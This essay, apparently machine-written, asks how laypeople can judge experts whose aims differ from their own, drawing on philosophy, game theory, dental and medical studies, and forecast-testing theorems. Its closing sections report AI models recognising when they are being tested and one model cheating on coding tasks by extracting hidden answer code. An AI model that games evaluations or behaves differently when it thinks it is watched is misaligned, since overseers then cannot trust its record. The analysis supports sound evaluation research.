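Some mistakes are much easier for a layperson to recognise than others. A patient whose left knee hurts can tell that something is wrong if the surgeon is preparing to operate on the right one. The patient should speak up, even if they could never tell whether the surgeon had misread a scan. The track-record argument therefore holds for misreading a scan but not for operating on the wrong knee.

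A preemptionist can reply that the surgeon was never the authority on which knee hurts. As Jäger reports, Grundmann and Jan Constantin have argued that a question falls outside an expert's domain when a layperson has an equally good way of answering it. For example, if an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, anyone can look for it on a clear night. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then lose their authority even if people looked and saw the comet. This consequence sounds odd, but people who can see the comet no longer need the astronomer's word for it. A more serious difficulty is that laypeople have to judge for themselves where the expert's domain ends, and they may judge badly.

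### Experts who abuse their authority

Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021) raises a further problem, that some experts use their authority as cover for abuse. One of her cases, which Hexsel discusses, is an American gynaecologist who sexually assaulted thousands of patients over 30 years. Suppose a patient objects, and such a doctor tells her that the procedure is standard. Whether it is standard is a question about gynaecology, so if his word replaces her reasons for doubt, she ought to believe him.

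Hexsel replies that preemption applies only to what an expert really believes, and a lie doesn't reveal that. Even if the patient doesn't yet suspect a lie, she can reason that the doctor would call the procedure standard whether or not he was assaulting her. His assurance is therefore no evidence that he isn't. This reasoning requires only logic and common knowledge about abusers, so preemption doesn't rule it out.

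Her reasoning is sound, but it would let patients discount this assurance from any doctor, since honest doctors also call their procedures standard. The patient must then judge by what the doctor is doing and by what she knows about normal examinations. Lackey wants people to be able to use this kind of evidence. Hexsel can defend preemption here only by allowing a large exception for cases where an expert's honesty is in doubt.

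### Autonomy in medical decisions

Preemption may also seem to threaten patients' autonomy. In *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy*, Brown (2024) notes that preemption would require patients to hold each medical belief exactly as firmly as their doctor does, and only because the doctor holds it. The total evidence view is less demanding, but patients who know little medicine would still have to give great weight to reasons they may not understand.

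Brown doesn't think depending on experts is in itself a threat to autonomy. People can't act on their values if they are badly mistaken about the facts. To choose a vasectomy autonomously, a man must know that it will make him infertile, but he can learn this from a doctor and needn't know the biology. Relatives can also help patients work out what they want without making the decision any less the patients' own. And patients can treat a doctor's word as evidence and accept or reject it by their own standards.

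She worries that doctors are often less expert than this picture assumes. She argues that patients find it hard in practice not to defer, whether or not they know about these limits. Patients may be ill and anxious, and doctors control access to many treatments.

A patient who defers completely to the doctor about the diagnosis may still have reason to doubt the recommended treatment, as Bennett's breast-cancer patient did. Popowicz defends an account of medical authority in which patients and doctors have distinct roles in decisions, but doctors keep their superior standing on medical knowledge.

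Lackey wants experts to act as advisers who explain their reasons and answer questions. She describes Matilda, an oncologist who must tell her patient Derek that he has pancreatic cancer. A competent colleague gave her the diagnosis but had no time to explain the test results. Matilda may know that the diagnosis is right, but Lackey thinks she shouldn't simply assert it, because she couldn't answer Derek's questions about it.

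Lackey also suggests that people can judge how clearly an adviser explains things and how well the adviser listens, even when they can't tell which of two advisers is more reliable. These qualities are valuable, but an adviser can have them and still be wrong. An explanation at least gives patients a chance to catch mistakes they can recognise, such as an operation planned for the wrong knee.

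## Whether knowledge is enough when the source has aims of its own

Patients rely on a doctor to give an honest opinion, whether they adopt it in place of their own or only weigh it alongside their own. A surgeon who is paid a fee for each operation has a reason to be dishonest. More knowledge wouldn't remove that reason, because a surgeon who knew everything would still want the fee. A patient who knows about the fee might still hope to learn something from the surgeon's advice by allowing for the fee's influence on it.

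### An all-knowing adviser with a small bias

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from an adviser whose aims differ from the listener's. In their model, the adviser knows the truth and sends a message to the listener, who then chooses an action that affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk because the adviser is free to lie and sending a message does not itself affect either party's payoff.

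Suppose a patient needs some amount of treatment, θ, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The patient chooses an amount y. The doctor knows θ exactly but would like the patient to have slightly more, by a bias b that the patient knows:

patient's loss = (y − θ)²

doctor's loss = (y − θ − b)²

Let b be 0.05. The patient can't believe any exact figure the doctor gives, because the doctor would always gain by raising it slightly. Subtracting 0.05 doesn't solve this, since a doctor who expected the subtraction would add 0.10, a patient who expected that would subtract 0.10, and so on.

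Vaguer messages can still be credible. Crawford and Sobel showed that when each side does the best it can given what the other does, the adviser in effect divides the range into intervals and reports only which one contains the truth. Here the doctor can say "a little" (for θ up to 0.13), "some" (0.13 to 0.47) or "a lot" (above 0.47), and the patient responds with the midpoint of the interval: 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. If θ is 0.13, the doctor would like 0.18, which is halfway between 0.07 and 0.30, so either of the first two messages suits the doctor equally well. If θ is any lower, the doctor prefers "a little", because "some" would lead to far more treatment than even the doctor wants.

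For this to work at every boundary, each interval must be longer than the one below it by 4b, so n intervals fit only if 2n(n − 1)b is less than 1. With a bias of 0.05, this value is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the doctor can send at most three distinct messages. With three messages, the patient's expected loss is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if the patient had no advice and chose 0.5. But if an adviser shared the patient's aims and knew only which quarter of the range contained θ, the expected loss would be about 0.005, a third of the loss with the all-knowing doctor.

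| Doctor's bias | Distinct messages | Patient's loss after hearing the doctor | Patient's loss if the doctor decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Once the bias passes about 0.016, the all-knowing doctor is less useful to listen to than an honest adviser who knows only which quarter of the range the answer lies in. At 0.25 or more, the doctor conveys nothing. These figures assume the best case, since at any level of bias the doctor can end up saying nothing meaningful and the patient ignoring it.

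The last column, however, shows the loss when the patient lets the doctor choose the amount. The patient then always gets b too much, for a loss of b². At a bias of 0.05, that is only half the loss with the honest adviser. The doctor's knowledge is still valuable, but it is lost when the patient can reinterpret what the doctor says. A patient with a slightly biased expert may therefore do better to grant the power of attorney that Dorst and colleagues describe than to ask for advice. This works only if the patient cannot take the decision back and knows that the bias is small, because at a bias of 0.30, letting the doctor decide is worse than guessing.

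In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof that the model's equilibria exist and confirmed the theorem. Laboratory results agree with the theory. In *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*, messages became less informative and actions matched the truth less often as the two players' preferences diverged.

### Advisers who cannot lie

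A biased adviser may be able to withhold information but not lie, perhaps because others can verify what the adviser says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models of this kind with cheap talk. According to Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2021) in *Persuading with Anecdotes*, early work on such models found that a seller ends up disclosing everything. Suppose a seller can prove a product's grade, from one to five. A seller with a five will prove it, so buyers will take silence to mean four at best. A seller with a four then has a reason to prove that, and the same reasoning continues down to the bottom grade.

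This reasoning fails if the seller might not know the grade, because the seller could then be silent out of ignorance. An adviser known to be omniscient can't be silent for that reason, so omniscience helps the listener in this case.

Advisers who tell only truths can still mislead by choosing which ones to tell. In Haghtalab and colleagues' model, a sender has seen several true anecdotes, each equal to the truth plus a random error, and passes on exactly one. If the listener can see the rule by which the sender chooses, the sender does best to choose a highly informative anecdote, however much the two differ in their aims. If the listener can't see the rule, the sender is tempted to pick an extreme anecdote. The listener allows for this and isn't misled on average, but extreme anecdotes indicate the truth less precisely.

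Haghtalab and colleagues conclude that a listener can rationally prefer a poorly informed source with the same aims to a knowledgeable one with different aims. Suppose the errors in anecdotes follow a Laplace distribution of scale 1, which has a sharp peak and fat tails. As a limiting case, suppose also that a biased expert always passes on the highest of a vast number of anecdotes. A listener who corrects perfectly for this still has an expected squared error of about 1.64. That error falls to 0.64 with a sender who shares the listener's aims, has seen only three anecdotes and passes on the middle one. This result depends on the fat tails. If errors had a fixed maximum, the highest of a vast number would be wrong by almost exactly that maximum, and the listener could subtract it.

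### How often experts exploit what buyers cannot see

Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, calls the patient's situation a "strategic expertise context". Both sides know that the expert knows far more, and their interests differ enough to give the layperson some reason for doubt. He complains that philosophers of testimony usually start from strangers giving directions, who have no reason to mislead anyone. Trusting by default may be reasonable there, but he thinks it stops being reasonable when the speaker has something to sell. On his view, someone who gets a true answer from an expert who might easily have deceived them is lucky and doesn't gain knowledge. He suspects that people are often in strategic contexts, but acknowledges that nobody has good data on how common they are.

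Economists have measured how some experts behave when they have aims of their own by studying credence goods, whose quality buyers often can't judge even after using them. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the category in 1973. The usual problems with selling such goods are overtreatment, undertreatment and charging for work the seller never did.

In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) sent one healthy-looking man in his twenties to 180 dentists, drawn at random from the 865 in the canton of Zurich. He brought the same x-ray to each visit, and it showed slight decay between two teeth, confined to the enamel. Swiss guidelines advise against filling such a tooth, and four dentists who helped design the study had each examined him and agreed he needed no treatment.

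Fifty of the 180 dentists recommended at least one filling. The published version of *Health Services as Credence Goods* reports the same rate, 28%. The fifty proposed between one and six fillings each, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs, and together they named 13 different teeth.

Some of the 50 may have been mistaken rather than dishonest, although the four reference dentists thought the case left hardly any room for error. But money seems to have mattered. Dentists who recommended fillings could offer an appointment after 6.2 working days on average, compared with 9.8 for the others, and honest mistakes shouldn't depend on how busy a dentist is. However, the experiment didn't assign waiting times at random, and less competent dentists may have shorter waits because patients avoid them. Dentists who displayed their price level, as Swiss rules require, were about 16 percentage points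 less likely to recommend a filling.

A Chinese study that Gottschalk and colleagues describe comes closer to isolating the motive. Lu (2014) varied whether patients had insurance and whether they planned to buy their medicine at the hospital, which would earn the doctor a kickback. Doctors prescribed significantly more expensive drugs to insured patients, but only when they stood to receive the kickback. They presumably knew as much about medicine in either case.

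A patient's knowledge can also affect what a doctor prescribes. In other Chinese hospitals, Currie and colleagues sent students to complain of the same flu-like symptoms. Doctors prescribed antibiotics to 39% of the students who showed that they knew about the misuse of antibiotics, and to 64% of the others. Gottschalk and colleagues point out that this kind of general knowledge doesn't help someone who needs to know what a shadow on their own x-ray means.

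### Liability, separate diagnosis and second opinions

The most direct remedy is to hold experts liable for bad advice. In laboratory markets, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter found that making sellers liable for solving the buyer's problem greatly improved results. This rule prevents undertreatment, but it doesn't stop a dentist from doing an unnecessary filling, because the patient still ends up with a sound tooth. To deter overtreatment, someone has to discover that the treatment was unnecessary.

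The size of the penalty also matters. Suppose the surgeon who can tell the sick from the healthy 90% of the time earns a fee for operating and nothing for declining, and cares only about money. If the surgeon thinks the patient is healthy, an operation has a 96% chance of being needless, but the surgeon will still operate unless the expected penalty for a needless operation is more than about 1.04 fees. If the surgeon thinks the patient is sick, the chance is still 25%, so an expected penalty of more than 4 fees would make the surgeon refuse. Between those limits, the surgeon makes the most money by operating only on patients the surgeon thinks are sick. If inspectors catch only one needless operation in ten, the penalty itself must be between about 10 and 40 fees.

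Guerrero makes a similar point about all attempts to align an expert's interests with a layperson's. Such attempts need some result that laypeople can observe, and they can misfire if they target the wrong result, as when bonuses tied to share prices lead executives to commit fraud. He adds that courts usually need other experts to decide whether a doctor was negligent. In his best example of alignment, which avoids these problems, the China Southern Airlines officials responsible for preparing its computers for the year 2000 had to be on a flight when the new year began.

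Another remedy is to get the diagnosis from someone who won't provide the treatment. In the running example, a patient who follows a surgeon who recommends an operation to everybody loses 1.25 units on average. A diagnostician with the same 90% skill and no interest in the operation would restore the original gain of 1.875, so the patient should be willing to pay up to that much for the diagnosis. Lu's result supports this approach, since doctors stopped favouring expensive drugs for insured patients when somebody else would sell them. But a diagnostician who is paid for each referral has the same motive as the surgeon to recommend the operation.

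A second opinion can correct the first expert's advice, and the prospect of one may make the first expert more careful. The Zurich figures suggest that second opinions would often correct the first. If the patient had gone from a dentist who recommended a filling to another of the 180 chosen at random, the second dentist would have disagreed in about 73% of cases. The patient would then face Goldman's problem of choosing between two experts, but would know that the recommendation was in doubt.

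The study found less sign of deterrence. In half of the visits, the patient said he had sent his x-ray to an online dental service and was waiting for its opinion. Dentists recommended needless treatment in 27% of those visits and 29% of the others. With only 90 visits of each kind, this doesn't rule out a reduction of as much as 15 percentage points. But according to Gottschalk and colleagues, *Second Opinions in Markets for Expert Services* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2016) found in the laboratory that second opinions may reduce overtreatment.

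Second opinions are much less useful if every expert has the same interest. Two surgeons who recommend an operation to everyone will always agree, and Guerrero warns that a consensus is reassuring only when the experts' incentives differ. For the same reason, he thinks making experts disclose their interests does little good when everyone already knows they are all selling something. He suggests keeping a public database of experts' records and choosing some experts at random, so that nobody can pick those with convenient opinions. Experts with opposing interests could also argue before the patient, if the patient can judge the argument.

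Ordinary competition does not reliably keep advisers honest. In another laboratory experiment, *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* (2013), sellers cheated significantly more when they competed on price than when prices were fixed. In Zurich, dentists with many competitors nearby were no less likely to recommend needless fillings.

### When the adviser's reasons are beyond the listener

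These remedies require the listener, or whoever designs the rules, to know roughly what the adviser wants. Philosophers of religion have considered an adviser that is all-knowing and perfectly good but whose aims may be impossible to know even roughly.

Their debate grew out of the argument that God does not exist because some suffering seems to serve no purpose, and a good God would not permit pointless suffering. Sceptical theists, who believe in God but doubt how much people can know of God's reasons, reply that people may grasp only a small part of what is good or bad and of how these things are connected. If people can't see a reason that would justify some evil, that is therefore poor evidence that there isn't one.

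Wielenberg (2010), in *Sceptical theism and divine lies*, turns this reply against those who use it:

1. If people's understanding is so limited, their failure to see a reason that would justify God in permitting an evil doesn't show that there is none.
2. By the same reasoning, their failure to see a reason that would justify God in lying to them doesn't show that there is none.
3. So for all they know, God has such a reason.
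4. They therefore don't know any claim for which God's word is their only evidence.

Wielenberg argues that this reasoning is at least as plausible as the sceptical theists' reply about suffering, so they must either accept its conclusion or give up the reply. He doesn't claim that God lies. God's omniscience doesn't remove the doubt, because the doubt is only about whether God would say what God knows.

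In *Sceptical theism and divine truths*, Segal holds that Wielenberg's argument is the less plausible of the two, so sceptical theists can keep their reply about suffering and still trust God's word. McBrayer and Swenson concede that God might lie. But in a passage quoted in Secular Frontier's *Wielenberg's Divine Lies, and McBrayer and Swenson's response* (2013), they say that, other things being equal, God would tell people only what was true. They regard this as a presumption that sceptical theism permits, even though it rules out judgements about what God would do all things considered.

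This reply is inadequate because one could equally say that, other things being equal, God would prevent suffering, and sceptical theists don't conclude from this that suffering that looks pointless counts against God. Secular Frontier objects that it is selective to be sceptical about God's reasons for permitting evil but not about God's reasons for lying. *Sceptical theism and a lying God* reviews both replies and develops two further arguments for Wielenberg's conclusion.

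The mere possibility of a lie does not make deference unreasonable. Suppose an all-knowing being tells the patient in the running example that they have the disease, and would say the opposite of the truth if it had a reason to deceive. The patient should still have the operation as long as the chance of such a reason is below 40%. But sceptical theists may be unable, on their own view, to say whether it is. Secular Frontier's later draft defending Wielenberg (2014) describes a version of sceptical theism on which nobody can reasonably call the probability of a hidden justifying reason high, low or middling, which would leave the patient with no figure to compare with 40%.

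If the being wanted only what was best for a person, a lie would also matter less to that person in deciding what to do than in deciding what to believe. It would deceive the patient about the disease only if the patient would be better off acting on the false belief. But a perfectly good being cares about everyone, and it might lie to benefit other people at the patient's expense. So the patient would have to know that the being put the patient's interests first.

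Wielenberg's argument is much weaker when applied to a surgeon, whose reasons for lying are mostly familiar, such as money, pride and fear of being sued. Patients can look for these motives, and governments can make rules about them. The argument is stronger when a listener understands less about what an adviser might be trying to achieve. Past honesty then offers only limited reassurance, because an adviser with an unknown plan might tell the truth whenever someone could check.

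## Whether a track record shows reliability on questions that cannot be checked

A patient who can't follow a surgeon's reasoning can still ask how the surgeon's earlier patients did. A long record is better evidence than a short one, but its value also depends on whether the earlier cases resemble the patient's own and whether the surgeon behaved differently because someone was recording the results.

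### A clean record from an honest source

Suppose a source gets each question wrong with probability p, and its errors are independent. The chance of n right answers in a row is then (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n right answers in a row, one can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. For 300 right answers, this limit is 1%. A single wrong answer among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

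The statistician Hanley stated this "rule of three" in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise call a technique safe because it has not yet harmed anyone. The rule applies to the earlier run of 47 patients without a serious loss.

The rule counts only the errors that somebody notices. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who find no reported harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If a checker catches only half of a source's errors, 300 apparently clean answers put the upper limit on its error rate at 2%. A record is also weaker evidence when its answers are right or wrong together. If the 300 answers come in ten batches, and each batch is either all right or all wrong, the record contains only ten trials and the error rate could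 be as high as 26%.

The limit also should not be used as an estimate of the error rate. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that people who use 95% limits in further calculations to be cautious may do worse as a result. If every error rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after 300 right answers is about 0.33%. Someone who used 1% instead would reject this source in favour of one known to err 0.5% of the time. Another standard way of representing ignorance gives 0.17%. Because the choice between them changes the answer, Winkler and his co-authors prefer to start from whatever is known about the source. Such knowledge can make even a short record informative. For example, a patient who thinks there is a 10% chance that an adviser is the 90% expert, and a 90% chance that the adviser is only flipping a coin, should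 be 68% confident of having the expert after five right answers out of five.

### How an ignorant forecaster can pass a test

Inferring reliability from a track record assumes that the source would have given the same answers if nobody had been checking them. But an adviser who knows how a test works may choose answers to pass it. This is easier when the answers are probabilities, because a single outcome seldom proves a probability wrong.

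The usual test of probability forecasts is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass this test in the long run, whatever the weather does. The forecaster has to randomise, because for any fixed rule, some sequence of weather is wet after every forecast of rain below 50% and dry after every other forecast, which makes the forecasts badly calibrated. A forecaster who picks at random between neighbouring figures, such as 49% and 51%, can avoid this because the weather can't depend on a random choice that hasn't been made yet.

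*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a much simpler rule for passing a weaker test, which compares the average forecast with how often the event happens. The forecaster keeps a running total of forecast minus outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The next forecast is 0.5 if the total is zero, 1 if it is negative, and 0 if it is positive.

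| Period | Forecast | Outcome | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |

After the first period, a right forecast leaves the total unchanged and a wrong one reverses its sign, so the total stays within 0.5 of zero. After six periods, the average forecast is 0.58 and the event has happened half the time, a gap of 0.08. After 1,000 periods, the gap is at most 0.0005.

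The forecasts themselves are terrible. The event happened after only one of the three forecasts of 1, so this forecaster would fail a calibration test. Their Brier score (average squared error) is 0.54, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

The natural response is to look for a better test, but Olszewski and Sandroni proved that none exists among tests with two properties:

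- The test rarely rejects a true expert, whatever process produces the outcomes.
- It uses only the outcomes observed and the forecasts actually made.

If such a test fails a true expert at most 5% of the time, someone who knows only how the test works can pass it with a probability as close to 95% as they like. This holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, however long the record.

In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (2008), Olszewski and Sandroni sketch the reasoning for a related class of tests. They treat the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. For any process that nature might choose, the true theory would probably pass. Under certain technical conditions, the minimax theorem of game theory then implies that a single random mixture of theories would probably pass whatever nature chose.

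Some track records are still informative, since a coin-flipper can't get all 300 out of 300 yes-or-no questions right. But a tester who demands such accuracy gives up the first property, because even a true expert would fail on events that are hard to predict. The theorem also assumes that the tester knows nothing about how the outcomes arise. Olszewski and Sandroni note that a tester who knew the outcomes were independent, with a fixed probability, could work out that probability from the data without any expert.

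### What it costs to catch a charlatan

One remedy is to score forecasters on accuracy as well as calibration. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) imagine that it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score separates them because it is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score, which measures how much outcomes vary among days with the same forecast. The refinement score is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second. Foster and Hart conclude that testers should look for expertise in the Brier score, since forecasters can always make their calibration score as small as they like.

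This change would benefit Alice, the rain forecaster from the earlier example. Her calibration score of about 0.002 is worse than the perfect zero of someone who says 40% every day, but her Brier score of 0.156 is better than that forecaster's 0.24. However, nobody can say what counts as a good Brier score without knowing how predictable the events are. On tosses of a fair coin, for example, even the best possible forecaster scores 0.25.

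Another remedy is to ask about situations that haven't arisen, such as whether it would rain on Thursday if it rained on Wednesday. In *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni require the expert to announce a complete theory at the start, giving the probability of the next outcome after every possible history. The tester picks out sets of outcome sequences that would be extremely unlikely if the theory were true, and rejects the theory if the actual sequence keeps falling in these sets as the tester makes them smaller and smaller. A true theory fails with probability zero, but a charlatan who picks a theory at random, by whatever method, is certain to fail on some sequences of outcomes.

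No doctor could supply such a theory, because it would need more than a million probabilities for only 20 yes-or-no outcomes. Even a complete theory doesn't let the tester catch a charlatan by any fixed date. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* shows that, whatever the test, a charlatan can pick any number of periods in advance and probably avoid rejection for that long. Testers can sometimes do better by refusing to consider certain theories, but they may then refuse the true one. Keeping the test secret isn't a general solution either. Olszewski and Sandroni find that a game in which the tester and the expert choose at the same time may have no equilibrium.

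In *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart 2009), the tester starts with some beliefs about how the outcomes arise. The tester makes forecasts from these beliefs, updates the beliefs as outcomes come in, and compares the probabilities that the tester and the expert gave to what actually happened. Suppose the tester says 50% each time and the expert says 80%. The ratio of the expert's probability to the tester's is 1.6 when the event happens and 0.4 when it doesn't. If the event happens 8 times in 10, the ratios multiply to 6.9, which favours the expert. If it happens 5 times in 10, they multiply to 0.11, which favours the tester.

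To pass, an expert must beat the tester in the long run and keep disagreeing enough with the tester. The second condition stops a charlatan from guessing until they are ahead and then copying the tester's forecasts forever. Under both conditions, a charlatan fails with probability 1 according to the tester's beliefs. The test also fails true experts when the tester quickly learns the right probabilities without help, but then the tester has little need for an expert. More seriously, the guarantee against charlatans depends on how good the tester's initial beliefs are. If the tester is sure that one of two theories is true and thinks them equally likely, a charlatan can pick one and pass about half the time.

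Forecasters can also serve as checks on one another. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (2008), Feinberg and Stewart describe a test that requires each forecaster to be calibrated for every combination of forecasts, not only for their own. They consider the months in which one forecaster gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise and another gives 30%. Unemployment can't rise in both 40% and 30% of those months, so if the two disagree in this way often enough, at least one will fail the test. A true expert always passes in the long run. If one is present, a charlatan fails under all but a small set of the processes that might produce the outcomes, where "small" has a technical meaning and doesn't refer to probability.

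This guarantee holds only if at least one of the forecasters is a true expert. A stricter version of the test will almost never pass both forecasters if both are charlatans, but it fails some true experts. Even the basic test depends on the forecasters disagreeing. If they always give the same figure, it is just the ordinary calibration test, which a forecaster can pass without any knowledge.

*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang 2026, first called *Redeeming Falsifiability?*) replaces the test with a contract. The adviser receives a payment, names the outcome they consider least likely, and pays a penalty if it happens. If being an expert only means already knowing the probabilities, every charlatan would accept any contract that every expert would accept. But experts may instead be people who know how to learn the probabilities. The paper cites geopolitical forecasting tournaments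 in which forecasters who revised their predictions more often also looked at more information and became more accurate over time.

Their example has two theories about, say, whether a treatment will work. One gives success a 75% chance and the other 25%, and a pilot study points to the right theory 75% of the time. Someone who thinks both theories equally likely has a 50% chance of paying the penalty. An expert who runs the study first can lower that chance to 37.5%. Suppose the payment is 36, the penalty is 80, and the study costs 2. The expert then expects to gain 4 (36 − 30 − 2), but a charlatan who can't run the study expects to lose 4 (36 − 40) and so refuses the contract.

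But a charlatan convinced the treatment has a 60% chance of success will name failure, expect to pay the penalty 40% of the time, and accept. The contract deters only charlatans who recognise their own uncertainty. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that any contract acceptable to all experts will also be acceptable to some charlatans, depending on what they believe. Their contract also works only if everyone can eventually see the outcome.

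### From checked questions to uncheckable ones

All these remedies require outcomes, but a record is most useful when there is no outcome to wait for. Sometimes the answer could have been checked but nobody checked it. Suppose an adviser has answered 10,000 questions, and a checker then picks 300 of the answers at random and finds no errors. With 95% confidence, the error rate among all 10,000 is below about 1%. This bound holds even if the adviser is strategic, because the adviser had to answer before anyone knew which answers would be checked.

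A random audit can't include questions whose answers can't be checked. An adviser's track record is evidence of reliability on those questions only if there is reason to think the adviser applies the same skill to them and is equally willing to tell the truth about them.

Skill on questions that can be checked may not carry over to questions that cannot. As Goldman's brake pad example showed, a mechanic can fit parts well and still be wrong about whether the car needed them. Uncheckable questions may also be harder. Suppose an adviser is right 99% of the time on questions that take a specialist a minute to check, 95% on those that take an hour, and 85% on those that take a day. If most of the record is one-minute questions, the overall figure will be close to 99%, but the trend suggests that the adviser would be right less than 85% of the time on a question that would take a year to check.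 Sorting the record by difficulty can reveal this decline, although nobody can be sure that it continues.

Some forecasters also need feedback to maintain a good record. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, show that calibrated forecasts protect listeners even if the forecaster knows nothing. Over a long run, someone who acts on the forecasts could not have done better, on average, by always choosing a different action when given a particular forecast. The forecaster who always says 50% in alternating weather is therefore harmless in this sense, though the forecasts are useless. But someone faking calibration relies on each outcome to adjust the next forecast. Without outcomes, they can no longer make these adjustments, and listeners lose this protection.

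To test whether a track record carries over to questions that cannot be checked, testers can ask questions whose answers will only become known later, such as whether a tumour will grow within two years. If the adviser does as well on these questions as on those with known answers, the earlier success didn't come merely from having seen the answers before. Delayed questions are a weaker test of honesty, because a strategic adviser who expects the truth to come out has a reason to be honest.

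Hidden test items are better for that purpose. A tester could mix scans from patients whose diagnosis surgeons later confirmed with scans from patients whose diagnosis nobody knows. This works only if the adviser can't tell which are which. If the adviser recognises 90% of the hidden items and is always honest on those, only about 30 of 300 clean results show how it behaves when it thinks nobody can check. The upper limit on its rate of dishonest answers to questions it takes to be real then rises from 1% to about 10%.

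### AI systems that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model which kind it was reading. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counted as half. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In each family of closed models, the newest scored highest.

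These scores don't translate directly into a recognition rate. Suppose a model's ratings of tests and real conversations form two bell curves of equal width. A model that scores 0.89 and classifies 10% of real conversations as tests will then recognise about two thirds of the tests. If it behaves well whenever it classifies a conversation as a test, 300 clean results limit its rate of misbehaviour in real use to about 3%. A model with the same score that classifies half of real conversations as tests will recognise 96% of the tests, and the limit rises to about 12%. On these assumptions, a clean record is weaker evidence when a model recognises some of the tests, but it is still useful.

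The actual effect could be smaller, because Li and colleagues measured what models can recognise when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. The measurements also depend on the material, since the model that produced a real-use transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes an earlier study by Needham and colleagues in which models distinguished tests from real use better than chance, but even the best did worse than a simple human baseline.

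There is evidence that models consider whether they are being tested without being asked. Li and colleagues recount that the evaluation group Apollo Research reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs designed to reveal scheming. Anthropic found that a later model, Sonnet 4.5, mentioned being tested more often as training progressed, rising from 20% to 80% of cases. Training aimed only at capabilities led OpenAI's o3 to reason about how to game its situation. Other researchers changed the internal signals associated with awareness of being tested in some models and found that safety-relevant behaviour changed too. This is the best reason to think that recognising a test affects its results, and not merely what models write about it. Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is, if it misbehaves because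 it has realised that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Developers can compare how often a model mentions being tested during safety evaluations with how often it does so in ordinary use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found similar rates in both for a model called Beam, except on an evaluation of attempts to bypass its safeguards. The report adds that a model's failure to mention a test doesn't show that it is unaware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports this, since simple statistical classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal states of all six models studied.

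Some suspicion among models that they are being tested may be unavoidable, because the most worrying tasks are often ones that no model yet performs in real use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an artificial setting. If the task itself makes a model suspicious, it should do so in real use too, so the test is still reasonably representative. That argument holds only if tests and real use contain the same mix of tasks.

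### AI systems that cheat on tests

An AI system can also spoil its record by scoring well without doing the task. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "50% time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in it than in any other public model tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

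| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting a cheat as a failure may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model for finding a hidden answer, a skill that is useless when someone wants working software and there is no hidden answer to find. Discarding the cheats removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR instead used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

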